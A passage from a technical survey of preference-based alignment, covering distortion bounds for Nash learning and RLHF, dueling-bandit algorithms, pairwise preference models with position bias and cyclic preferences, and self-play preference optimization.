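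With cyclic preferences, RLHF converged on one color, while self-play produced each of the three colors about a third of the time. The self-play run also had a bonus for randomness, which favors an even mixture on its own, so the even split is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither method had a KL penalty. The experiments mostly confirm that the algorithms do what the theory predicts on a three-word problem.

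### How strongly people feel

Blue is not obviously the right answer. Every voter ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. If a first choice is worth 1 to a voter, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice 0, red is worth 0.7 on average and blue 0.6. But blue is worth more if the majority cares strongly about getting it and the others hardly care. Majority margins count mild and strong preferences equally, which is the oldest objection to Condorcet's approach.

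The usual reply is that a reward model can't recover the missing information either, because the comparisons don't contain it. For example, a 50–50 split could come from a population that is indifferent or one that is bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn more, such as asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long people take to decide. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

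Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this lack of information can reduce average utility. They assume that each user assigns every response a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with those utilities, preferring y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). The larger β is, the more reliably choices follow utilities. To define the distortion of a training method, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the policy the method produces, and take the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit. If the policy must stay within some KL divergence of μ, the best achievable utility is calculated under the same constraint.

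The results depend on one quantity:

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(β) | at least D(β) |
| Nash learning | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF and DPO | at most D(β)², at least about β when β is large | can grow exponentially with β |

The first row bounds what any method can guarantee when there are many possible responses. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D(β) is about 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. For RLHF without a KL limit, the proven guarantee is about 18%.

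An example with two groups of users shows why no method can do much better. β is still 4.6, and 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all others. The other 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of about 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

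The proof for Nash learning is also short. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β its average slope between zero and β, which is smaller because σ flattens out. For any two utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − u')) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓu')

Averaging over users and responses gives the same inequality for win rates and average utilities. Let π be the Nash policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. Because π wins at least half the time against π', the left-hand side is at least zero. So L times the average utility of π is at least ℓ times that of π', and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(β). The proof uses only the fact that the opponent in the game could have played π'.

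RLHF has no such protection. In the exponential case, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The fitted scores are accurate for that response but wrong about the two that the policy can choose between, so training favors the worse one. If the two responses in each pair aren't sampled independently, the distortion can be unlimited. However, the exponential case requires comparison data very different from the reference policy's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the data match that output, and online training, which compares the policy's own responses, may be closer to that case. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that RLHF does worse on typical preferences.

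### Whom the lottery serves

High average utility can hide poor results for some users. If 60% of people share a favorite response, it is the Condorcet winner, and a policy that always chooses it never gives the other 40% their favorite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes policies that reflect each group's share of the population.

When the von Neumann winner randomizes, some users are unlucky. In the A-B-C example, one user in six gets B, although 80% of comparisons favor A over B. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be hard to defend in a presidential election, but argue that it is more acceptable when a group decides often and the luck evens out, as when coworkers choose where to have lunch. A language model answers constantly, but a person who asks an important question once gets a single draw. The randomness may at least be limited, since Dudík and colleagues checked more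 than a million sets of preferences from the web search data and never found a von Neumann winner that used more than five options. Most used one or three.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured harm to particular groups using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person, then used the ratings to calculate distortion within six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.12 when choosing a coffee completely at random. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups.

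Their remedy lets the mixture depend on which groups a user belongs to. In theory, this extends the D(β) guarantee to every group at once. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. In a second test, which used model-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", it reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.36 to 1.07. The method works only if the developer chooses the groups in advance and knows which ones each user belongs to.

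## Dueling bandits as the starting point

Researchers studied how to learn from comparisons alone well before anyone applied the idea to language models. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder et al., 2009) gave the problem its usual form. In each of T rounds, a learning algorithm picks two of K options, possibly the same one twice, and observes only which one wins. The win probabilities are fixed but unknown, and the algorithm must choose well while it is still learning them. The name comes from the ordinary bandit problem, in which a gambler plays one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", per round and sees what it pays.

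### Why search engines needed comparisons

Yue and colleagues considered a search system newly installed on a company's internal network. It comes with K ranking functions, and nobody knows which one suits the company's documents. Clicks are available as feedback, but they make poor scores because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics* examined eight absolute measures on the arXiv preprint archive's search engine, including the number of clicks and how often users rephrased a query. None reliably reflected the quality of the results at the sample sizes studied.

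With interleaving, a search engine merges the results of two ranking functions into one list and infers from clicks which function the user prefers. An A/B test instead shows each function's results to a separate group of users. Users vary so much that such a test can take millions of queries to detect a difference, as Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski (2016) note in *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*. But interleaving experiments on live users give worse service to everyone who sees results from a bad ranking function.

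### Regret for duels

Regret measures that price. In the ordinary bandit problem, it is the reward the learner would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus the reward it did earn. A duel has no visible reward, so Yue and colleagues instead count how often users would have preferred the best option, y⋆, to the two on offer. In the averaged form that Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) give in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a duel between y and y' costs

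½ [P(y⋆ ≻ y) − ½] + ½ [P(y⋆ ≻ y') − ½]

and the regret is the sum of these costs over all T rounds. If y⋆ beats A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time, a duel between A and B costs 0.15, and a duel between y⋆ and A costs 0.10. Only a duel between y⋆ and itself is free, and its result is a coin flip that contains no information. This is the main difference from ordinary bandits, where choosing the best option costs nothing and still improves the estimate of its reward. (A more lenient measure, weak regret, counts only the better of the two options, so any duel that includes y⋆ is free.)

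### Assuming an ordering

Interleaved Filter, the algorithm in the 2009 paper, keeps one option as its candidate and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops any option that the candidate beats with high confidence. When another option beats the candidate with high confidence, that option becomes the new candidate, and the algorithm also drops every option that was trailing the old one, however narrowly. Once a single option remains, the algorithm plays it against itself for the remaining rounds.

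Dropping the trailing options is safe only under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that the options have an order and that, if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X beats Z by at least the larger of the other two margins. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition, but real preferences may not. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) reports interleaving results for six ranking functions on the arXiv search engine. Function A beat B with probability 55% and B beat D with probability 56%, but A beat D with probability only 54%. When the condition fails, Interleaved Filter may work through a large share of the options as candidates, and its regret can grow with K² instead of K.

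Their own algorithm, Beat the Mean, compares each option with randomly chosen rivals and repeatedly discards the one with the worst average. It still assumes an ordering, but lets the best option's margins fall short of strong transitivity by a factor γ, which is 1.5 in the search data. The developer must choose γ in advance. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) points out that if γ is set too low, the algorithm can settle on the Borda winner, which has the best average win rate, even though another option beats it. A high γ makes the guarantee nearly worthless, because the regret bound contains γ⁷. In one of the paper's test problems, with 16 ranking functions, γ was 4.85, which multiplies the bound by about 63,000.

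### Assuming a single best option

The algorithm that Zoghi and colleagues propose, RUCB, requires only a Condorcet winner. For every pair of options, it computes an optimistic estimate of the probability that y beats y':

U(y, y') = (share of their duels that y has won) + √(α ln t / n)

Here n is the number of duels between the two options so far, t is the current round and α is a constant above ½. RUCB picks as champion an option whose estimate is at least ½ against every rival. The challenger is the option with the highest estimate against the champion. Because the champion's estimate against itself is ½, it plays itself only when no rival's optimistic estimate against it reaches ½. In simulations based on search data, with up to 64 ranking functions, RUCB eventually accumulated 5 to 10 times less regret than Condorcet SAVAGE, an earlier method that relies on the same assumption.

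Whether a Condorcet winner exists depends on the data. Zoghi and colleagues found one in more than 97% of subsets of their 64 ranking functions at every subset size, although complete orderings quickly became rare as subsets grew. Dudík and colleagues ran a similar test with 136 other functions and a simulated user looking for general information on a topic. In that test, the probability of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the number of functions grew.

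Without a Condorcet winner, every option loses to some other option, so accurate estimates lead RUCB to rule out all of them as champion. It then picks its champion at random from all K options, including any that lose to every other option. The regret above is also undefined, because there is no y⋆.

### Assuming a utility to climb

Comparing K separate options is impractical when the options are settings of a ranking function with hundreds of adjustable weights. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) proposed Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD) for this case. The algorithm draws a random unit vector u and compares the current setting w with a nearby setting, w + δu. If the new setting wins, the algorithm moves w to w + ηu. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

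A single win is weak evidence about which way to go, but the errors average out. Let g be the gradient of the new point's win probability. When δ is small, w + δu beats w with probability of about ½ + δ(u · g). The ½ adds nothing to the average step because the random directions average to zero. The average step is therefore ηδg/d, where d is the number of weights, and it points uphill.

The proof assumes that a smooth, strictly concave utility determines the win probabilities, so there is only one peak. If the utility had several peaks, DBGD could get stuck on a low one. No utility can represent cyclic preferences, so a series of local wins could lead in a circle. The method tolerated some violations of these assumptions in simulation. Yue and Joachims ran ten million comparisons on a web search dataset to tune a ranking function with 367 weights, using a measure of ranking quality that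 had jumps and local peaks. DBGD scored 0.596 out of 1, compared with 0.612 for a standard method trained on relevance labels for individual documents.

### Sparring

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, turned the duel into two ordinary bandit problems. In their method, Sparring, two bandit learners each pick one option. The learner whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. In all 16 simulated settings, Sparring had lower regret than the four other algorithms, which included Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean.

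Ailon and colleagues could not prove that Sparring works with learners designed for fixed reward distributions, because each learner's rewards depend on what the other is currently playing, and the two might get stuck together in a poor state. Doubler, another of their algorithms, avoids this by keeping the opponent's distribution fixed during each stretch of training. Each stretch is twice as long as the last, and a single learner trains against random draws from its own choices in the previous stretch. Doubler has a proven regret bound, but the bound includes an extra factor of log T when the underlying learner's regret is logarithmic.

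The difficulty disappears if both learners are designed for rewards that an adversary can change every round. Sparring then requires no assumption about the preferences, but its guaranteed regret grows faster:

| Algorithm | Assumption | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Ordering with strong transitivity | (K/ε) log T |
| Beat the Mean | Ordering with violations up to γ | γ⁷(K/ε) log T |
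| RUCB | Condorcet winner | log T, multiplied by a sum over pairs of options |
| DBGD | Smooth, strictly concave utility | T^(3/4) |
| Sparring with adversarial learners | None | √(KT), ignoring logarithms |

In the table, ε is the smallest margin by which the best option beats another. After a million duels, log T is about 14, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, although the constants also matter. Yue and colleagues proved that, under Interleaved Filter's assumptions, no algorithm can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor. The √T rate is also close to the best possible in an adversarial setting, where the options' utilities can change arbitrarily. Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2016) proved a lower bound of order √(KT) for this setting in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*.

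### Duels with a context

The best ranking depends on the query, just as the best response depends on the prompt. Dudík and colleagues therefore let the learner see a context x before each duel and compare the learner with a fixed set Π of policies. In their paper, a policy is a rule that picks one option for each context, so a language model is closer to a distribution over policies.

The policies in Π become the options in a larger game. Their win rates P(π ≻ π') form a matrix with one row and one column for each policy, so a thousand policies give a million entries. This game also has a von Neumann winner, a distribution over policies that no policy in Π beats more than half the time, though a policy outside Π might.

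Dudík and colleagues also replace the missing y⋆ in the definition of regret. If the learner plays yₜ against y'ₜ in context xₜ, its regret is

max over π in Π of Σₜ [P(π(xₜ) ≻ yₜ | xₜ) + P(π(xₜ) ≻ y'ₜ | xₜ) − 1]

This regret compares the learner's choices with the single policy that would have done best against all of them. Suppose there is only one context and C beats A with probability 0.6. A learner that always plays A against itself then has a regret of at least 0.2 per round, because C would have had that probability of beating each copy of A. A learner that draws both options from the von Neumann winner gives no challenger an advantage on average. Dividing the regret by 2T gives the exploitability of the learner's average play, counting only challengers in Π.

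To keep this regret low, Dudík and colleagues let two copies of Exp4.P spar. Exp4.P is a bandit algorithm that maintains a probability for each policy and tolerates adversarial rewards. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let rₜ be the first copy's result in round t. The algorithm guarantees each copy a total at most R below what any fixed policy π would have earned against the same opponents. Ignoring sampling noise,

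- for the first copy: Σ rₜ ≥ (π's total against every y'ₜ) − R
- for the second copy: −Σ rₜ ≥ (π's total against every yₜ) − R

Adding the two lines cancels the left-hand sides, so π's combined total is at most 2R. Converting scores to probabilities halves this bound, so the regret is at most R, which is of order √(KT ln|Π|), where |Π| is the number of policies. Averaging the first copy's distributions over all rounds also gives an approximate von Neumann winner. The guarantee is for this average, not for the last round's distribution.

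The number of duels needed grows only with the logarithm of |Π|, but time and memory grow with |Π| itself. If each policy takes 100 bits to describe, there are about 10³⁰ policies. The natural logarithm of that number is only 69, but no computer can store a probability for each policy.

Dudík and colleagues get around this with a classification oracle, a routine that takes a loss for each option in each context and returns the policy in Π with the lowest total loss. An ordinary classification algorithm can approximate it. The learner first compares random pairs. After each duel, it records K² times the result for that pair and zero for all others, which is correct on average because each pair is drawn with probability 1/K². It then solves the estimated game offline. In one version, two players repeatedly call the oracle for the best reply to everything the other has played so far, with some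 random noise added. In the other, one player plays exact best replies while its opponent takes small gradient steps.

Time and memory now grow at most with the logarithm of |Π|, but the first version makes on the order of K⁶ ln|Π|/s⁴ oracle calls to get within a margin s of the von Neumann winner. With ten options and s = 0.1, that is ten billion calls, before multiplying by the logarithm and constants. Regret also rises to order T^(2/3), because the learner spends many rounds on random duels. Dudík and colleagues defend this kind of exploration on the grounds that large industrial systems often can't adjust their exploration as results arrive.

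### What language model training kept and dropped

Language model training borrows most directly from dueling bandits in its objective, the von Neumann winner. The idea of solving the game by having learners play each other comes from Sparring, and later work simplified this to one policy playing itself. Developers must still choose which responses to compare, so they also have to explore. Rémi Munos, who coauthored the RUCB paper, is also first author on *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

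Work on language models mostly stopped considering regret during training. A search engine's users are affected by every bad result, but a language model developer can discard bad responses generated during training and release only the final model. The relevant measure is closer to what Busa-Fekete and colleagues call sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to find a good answer, which counts every comparison equally.

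Language model training also dropped live human duels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods that don't require people to be continuously present or make training wait for their answers. A preference model usually supplies the comparisons instead. This makes them easy to obtain, but they only approximate the preferences of the people the model is supposed to serve, whereas the search engine learned from its own users.

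A language model also doesn't choose from a short list of options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a bound that grows with √K is too large to be useful. DBGD doesn't need a list, but its average step shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of weights, and a large language model has billions. Policy gradient methods vary the sampled response instead of the weights. They then use the model's probabilities to calculate how to change every weight to make the winning response more likely.

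## Models and judges that compare two responses

Training against a preference function takes far more comparisons than people can make, so a model usually has to predict their choices. Unlike a reward model, which scores one response at a time, a preference model takes two responses and returns an estimate of P(y ≻ y' | x), written P̂ below. Developers can train a network that takes both responses as input, prompt a general language model to choose between them, or turn each response into a vector and compare the vectors.

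### Reading both responses together

PairRM (2023) is the usual example of a small network that takes both responses as input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) developed the design in *LLM-Blender* to pick the best of the answers from 11 language models. They argued that a network that scores answers separately can miss small differences between good answers.

The network joins the prompt and the two responses into one sequence, with a marker in front of each part. An encoder in which every token can attend to every other token processes the sequence and produces a vector for each marker. A small output layer combines the prompt's vector with each response's vector to give each response a score. Unlike a reward model's score, each score also depends on the other response. Applying the logistic function σ to the difference between the two scores gives the probability that one response is preferred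 to the other.

Preference models usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. If y beat y' in the data, the loss for that pair is

−log P̂(y ≻ y' | x)

The log loss is 0.11 when the model gives the actual winner a 90% chance of winning, and 2.30 when it gives the winner a 10% chance. A Bradley-Terry reward model minimizes the same loss, but it can only make predictions of the form σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

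PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters. According to its LLM-Blender model card, it agreed with human verdicts on the MT-Bench test 59% of the time, compared with 56% for UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and 64% for GPT-4. Random guessing would have scored 34%. The models were trained on different data, so these results don't show how much reading both responses together helps. PairRM reads at most 412 tokens of each response, and many answers from current models are longer than that.

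### Asking a language model to choose

A prompted judge needs no extra training. To compare summaries, Munos and colleagues told a model that it was an expert rater, showed it a text and two summaries, and asked it to output 1 or 2. The developer can take the probabilities of these two tokens and rescale them to sum to one. If "1" has probability 0.6 and "2" has 0.2, the first summary wins with probability 0.75. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the developer has to sample the judge several times and count the verdicts.

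The developer can also fine-tune a prompted model on human comparisons with the cross-entropy loss, turning it into a trained preference model.

### Position bias

Both designs take the responses as input in a particular order, and the order can change the result. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. Encoders don't have this restriction, but order can still affect them because they represent each token's position.

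Let f(y, y') be the probability the model assigns to y winning when y comes first. Antisymmetry requires f(y, y') + f(y', y) = 1. If f(A, B) = 0.8 and f(B, A) = 0.4, the sum is 1.2, so the model favors whichever response comes first.

Position bias would distort training. A policy should win half of its comparisons with a copy of itself, but if its response always comes first, and the judge picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time, the policy appears to beat the copy. The bias can also create a cycle among three equally good responses, if A comes first against B, B against C, and C against A.

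Averaging over both orders restores antisymmetry:

P̂(A ≻ B) = ½ [f(A, B) + 1 − f(B, A)] = ½ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7

Swapping A and B in the formula gives 0.3, and the two results add up to one for any values of f. Jiang and colleagues instead subtract the score difference in one order from the score difference in the other. If the bias adds a constant to the log-odds, subtraction cancels it exactly, whereas averaging probabilities leaves the result slightly too close to one half.

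Neither correction can recover information the judge never used, so a judge that always picks the first response ends up at 50% for every pair. Both corrections also double the number of calls. Jiang and colleagues also shuffle the order of the responses during training, which adds no calls, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output of such models as still highly asymmetric, though it gives no measurements.

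### Comparing vectors

The general preference model that Zhang and colleagues propose avoids position bias by reading each response separately. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, y has the vector (a, b) and y' has the vector (a', b'), and the log-odds that y wins are

s(y ≻ y' | x) = ab' − ba'

In matrix form, this is the inner product of Rv and v', where v and v' are the two vectors and R is the antisymmetric matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so antisymmetry holds exactly. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a − a', as in the Bradley-Terry model.

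To represent a cycle, place three responses at equal distances around a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Their scores are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| B | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.87), or about 70%. In general, a response on the circle beats every response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it.

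For longer vectors, the model applies the formula to each successive pair of coordinates, weights the results by numbers that it computes from the prompt, and adds them up. The loss for a pair in which y beat y' is

−log σ(s(y ≻ y' | x)/0.1)

Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length one, so with weights of 1, s cannot exceed 1. Without dividing by 0.1, the predicted probability of a preference could never exceed σ(1), or about 73%.

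Zhang and colleagues prove that 2K coordinates are enough for the model to represent any preferences among K responses. In practice they used no more than eight, so their model can only approximate complicated preferences.

The vector model was tested on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. The vector model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50–63% for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, which can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it could not have exceeded 67%. However, the four datasets had only 216 to 363 examples each. The models trained for 50 passes over them and were tested on other pairs from the same data. The result confirms that the vector model can store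 cycles, but is weak evidence that it can predict them for new prompts.

### The cost of comparing many responses

Some training methods estimate each response's win rate against all the others in a group. The number of model calls then depends heavily on the design:

| Design | Calls for K responses | K = 5 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model or vector model | K | 5 | 64 |
| Reading pairs together, one order | K(K − 1)/2 | 10 | 2,016 |
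| Reading pairs together, both orders | K(K − 1) | 20 | 4,032 |

The vector model still compares every pair, but each comparison takes only a few multiplications once the vectors exist. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes advantage of this by sampling a group of responses for each prompt, embedding each one, and computing a separate table of scores for every pair of coordinates.

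The number of comparisons grows quickly when a language model judges every pair of responses. To build a test set, Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge all 55 pairs among 11 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, or 275,000 pairs. Munos and colleagues sample only two responses per prompt, so they need one comparison, or two if the pair is judged in both orders.

If only the best response matters, Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping a current winner and comparing it with each remaining candidate in turn, which takes only K − 1 comparisons. This works if the preferences have a consistent order. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the result depends on the order in which the candidates arrive. The procedure picks C if the order is A, B, C, and A if it is B, C, A.

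### Dependence on the data

Munos and colleagues claim another advantage for preference models, which is that they depend less than reward models on the policy that produced the training responses. Suppose people prefer y to y' with probability p, and the model predicts q. The expected loss for this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = p. A policy that produces the pair more often gives this loss more weight but doesn't move its minimum. A model that can choose q freely for every pair therefore learns the same probabilities from any policy, provided the policy sometimes produces those pairs.

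A reward model has to fit every pair with one set of scores, so when Bradley-Terry fails, the scores depend on the mix of responses in the data, as in the earlier example of the two-thirds cycle. Munos and colleagues conclude that a developer who alternates between collecting data and training must relearn the reward model each time, but can keep the preference model and update it with new comparisons. The preference model has this advantage only to the extent that Bradley-Terry fails. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, one set of scores fits every pair, so the reward model doesn't depend on the mix either.

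With finite data, the argument is much weaker. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate model will be more accurate where it has seen more comparisons, and they expect lower sensitivity in general but don't prove it. A thousand responses to a prompt form 499,500 pairs, and a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. The model has to infer the rest from similar pairs, using the same weights for all of them, so improving accuracy on some pairs can reduce it on others, much as in a reward model.

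Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that training data don't directly constrain a preference model on comparisons unlike those in the data, and that a policy in training can move toward the model's errors on such comparisons. They look for poorly learned comparisons by measuring how much several preference models disagree, but this misses errors that all the models share. A reward model has the same problem, but it assumes each response has a single score, which lets it generalize from fewer comparisons. A preference model's greater flexibility could therefore be a disadvantage when data are scarce.

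### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The vector model has trouble with a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two coordinates, this is impossible. A response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, while the members of a cycle extend all the way around the circle. Four coordinates can represent such a case, but Huang and colleagues argue that representing a ranking through rotations remains fragile. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector model:

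s(y ≻ y' | x) = [r(x, y) − r(x, y')] + cyclic term

A large enough difference in scores outweighs the cyclic term, which can't exceed a fixed size.

It is possible to split any set of log-odds in this way. Take the earlier oracle that prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with 0.7 and C to A with 0.6. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself. This gives 0.33 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.15 for C. Subtracting the score differences leaves the same cyclic part on every link:

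- A against B: 1.39 = 0.51 + 0.88
- B against C: 0.85 = −0.03 + 0.88
- C against A: 0.41 = −0.47 + 0.88

The preferences form a cycle here because the cyclic part is larger than any score difference that opposes it. Preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive, as Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. In an example from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), three responses have neighboring scores that differ by 1, and their order holds until the cyclic part reaches 2. Singh and Davidov consider intransitive preferences likely, but not certain, once a statistical test detects a cyclic part. A better fit from adding a cyclic term is therefore some evidence that preferences cycle, but not proof.

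The trained hybrid doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part either. The theory requires the response vectors to average to zero, but in one Gemma-2B-it model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic term may contain some of the ranking.

### Accuracy on reward benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Its harder successor, RewardBench 2, mostly tests whether the model can find the best of four. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the vector and hybrid models, it uses the better of two vector sizes.

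| Test and base model | Results from | Bradley-Terry | Vector model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 80.4 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.6 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
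| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

Huang and colleagues repeated the Gemma experiment, which had shown the largest gain. The vector model's lead over Bradley-Terry shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2, almost entirely because they trained a better Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues had also reported a lead of 7.4 points with six coordinates, but Huang and colleagues did not repeat that setting.

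On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beats Bradley-Terry by 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. Huang and colleagues report no error bars. They emphasize the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, but the scores on those questions are all multiples of 1/102, which suggests that there are 102 of them. If so, the hybrid leads Bradley-Terry by only two questions with Gemma and one with Llama. With Llama, the hybrid scored 60.1% on mathematics, compared with 64.5% for Bradley-Terry.

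These results cover only models that read each response separately, so they don't measure what a network gains from seeing both at once. The source of the hybrid's small lead is also uncertain, because changes in training details can matter about as much as the cyclic term. When Huang and colleagues stopped scaling the vectors to length one in a larger version of the Llama hybrid, its average rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, above every version of the full method.

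## Self-play with a single policy

Three inequalities were enough to solve the A-B-C example, but a language model has far too many possible responses to solve for the equilibrium directly. Developers instead have to train the policy toward it by repeatedly comparing the policy's responses and making the winners more likely. Swamy and colleagues proved that this can work with a single policy that competes only against itself, a method they call Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

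### Learning without regret

Suppose a learner plays T rounds. In round t it chooses a policy πₜ, and its opponent chooses π'ₜ. The learner's regret is the number of extra wins it could have expected from the best fixed policy:

Reg(T) = max over π of Σₜ P(π ≻ π'ₜ) − Σₜ P(πₜ ≻ π'ₜ)

A learner is no-regret if its average regret, Reg(T)/T, approaches zero whatever the opponent does. For example, if the opponent always answers A, the learner must eventually answer C nearly all the time, because C is the only response that beats A.

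Now let two no-regret learners play each other, with regrets R and R'. Write π̄ and π̄' for the averages of their policies over all rounds. A fixed policy's average win rate over the rounds equals its win rate against the opponent's average policy. As in the sparring proof by Dudík and colleagues, adding the two regret bounds cancels the learners' own results, because each win for one is a loss for the other. For any policy π, this leaves

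P(π ≻ π̄') ≤ ½ + (R + R')/T

No policy can beat either learner's average by more than (R + R')/T, so both averages approach equilibrium. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used similar reasoning to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

### Why one copy is enough

Training two language models against each other takes twice the memory, and adversarial training is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove by induction that the second model is unnecessary.

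Two copies of the same learning algorithm start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, if the algorithm needs any. In round t, the first copy has policy πₜ and the second has policy π'ₜ. The first copy's payoff for a response y is P(y ≻ π'ₜ). The second copy's payoff for y is 1 − P(πₜ ≻ y), which equals P(y ≻ πₜ) by antisymmetry. If πₜ = π'ₜ, these payoffs are identical, so both copies make the same update and have the same policy in round t + 1. By induction, their policies never differ, so the developer needs to run only one copy.

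The bound also becomes simpler. A policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so the learner's total is exactly T/2, and the definition of regret gives

max over π of P(π ≻ π̄) − ½ = Reg(T)/T

The left-hand side is the exploitability of the average policy. Swamy and colleagues state the bound as 2Reg(T)/T because they add up what both players could gain. The result holds for any no-regret algorithm. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equality for a class of games with many players.

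### The multiplicative-weights update

The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. In self-play, it multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x)) / Zₜ(x)

Here P(y ≻ πₜ | x) is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over responses y' from πₜ, and Zₜ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the exact solution for reward-based training, with the win rate in place of the reward, the current policy in place of μ, and 1/η in place of τ. Each update therefore maximizes the win rate against the current policy, minus a penalty for moving away from it.

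To see why the algorithm has no regret, take any fixed policy π and follow its KL divergence from the learner. For a single prompt, the update gives

KL(π ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π ‖ πₜ) − η P(π ≻ πₜ) + log Zₜ

Because πₜ wins half the time against itself and every win rate lies between 0 and 1, log Zₜ lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. Whenever π beats the current policy by more than η/8, the learner therefore moves closer to π. This can't go on forever, because a KL divergence can't fall below zero. Adding up T rounds gives

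P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ ½ + KL(π ‖ π₁)/(ηT) + η/8

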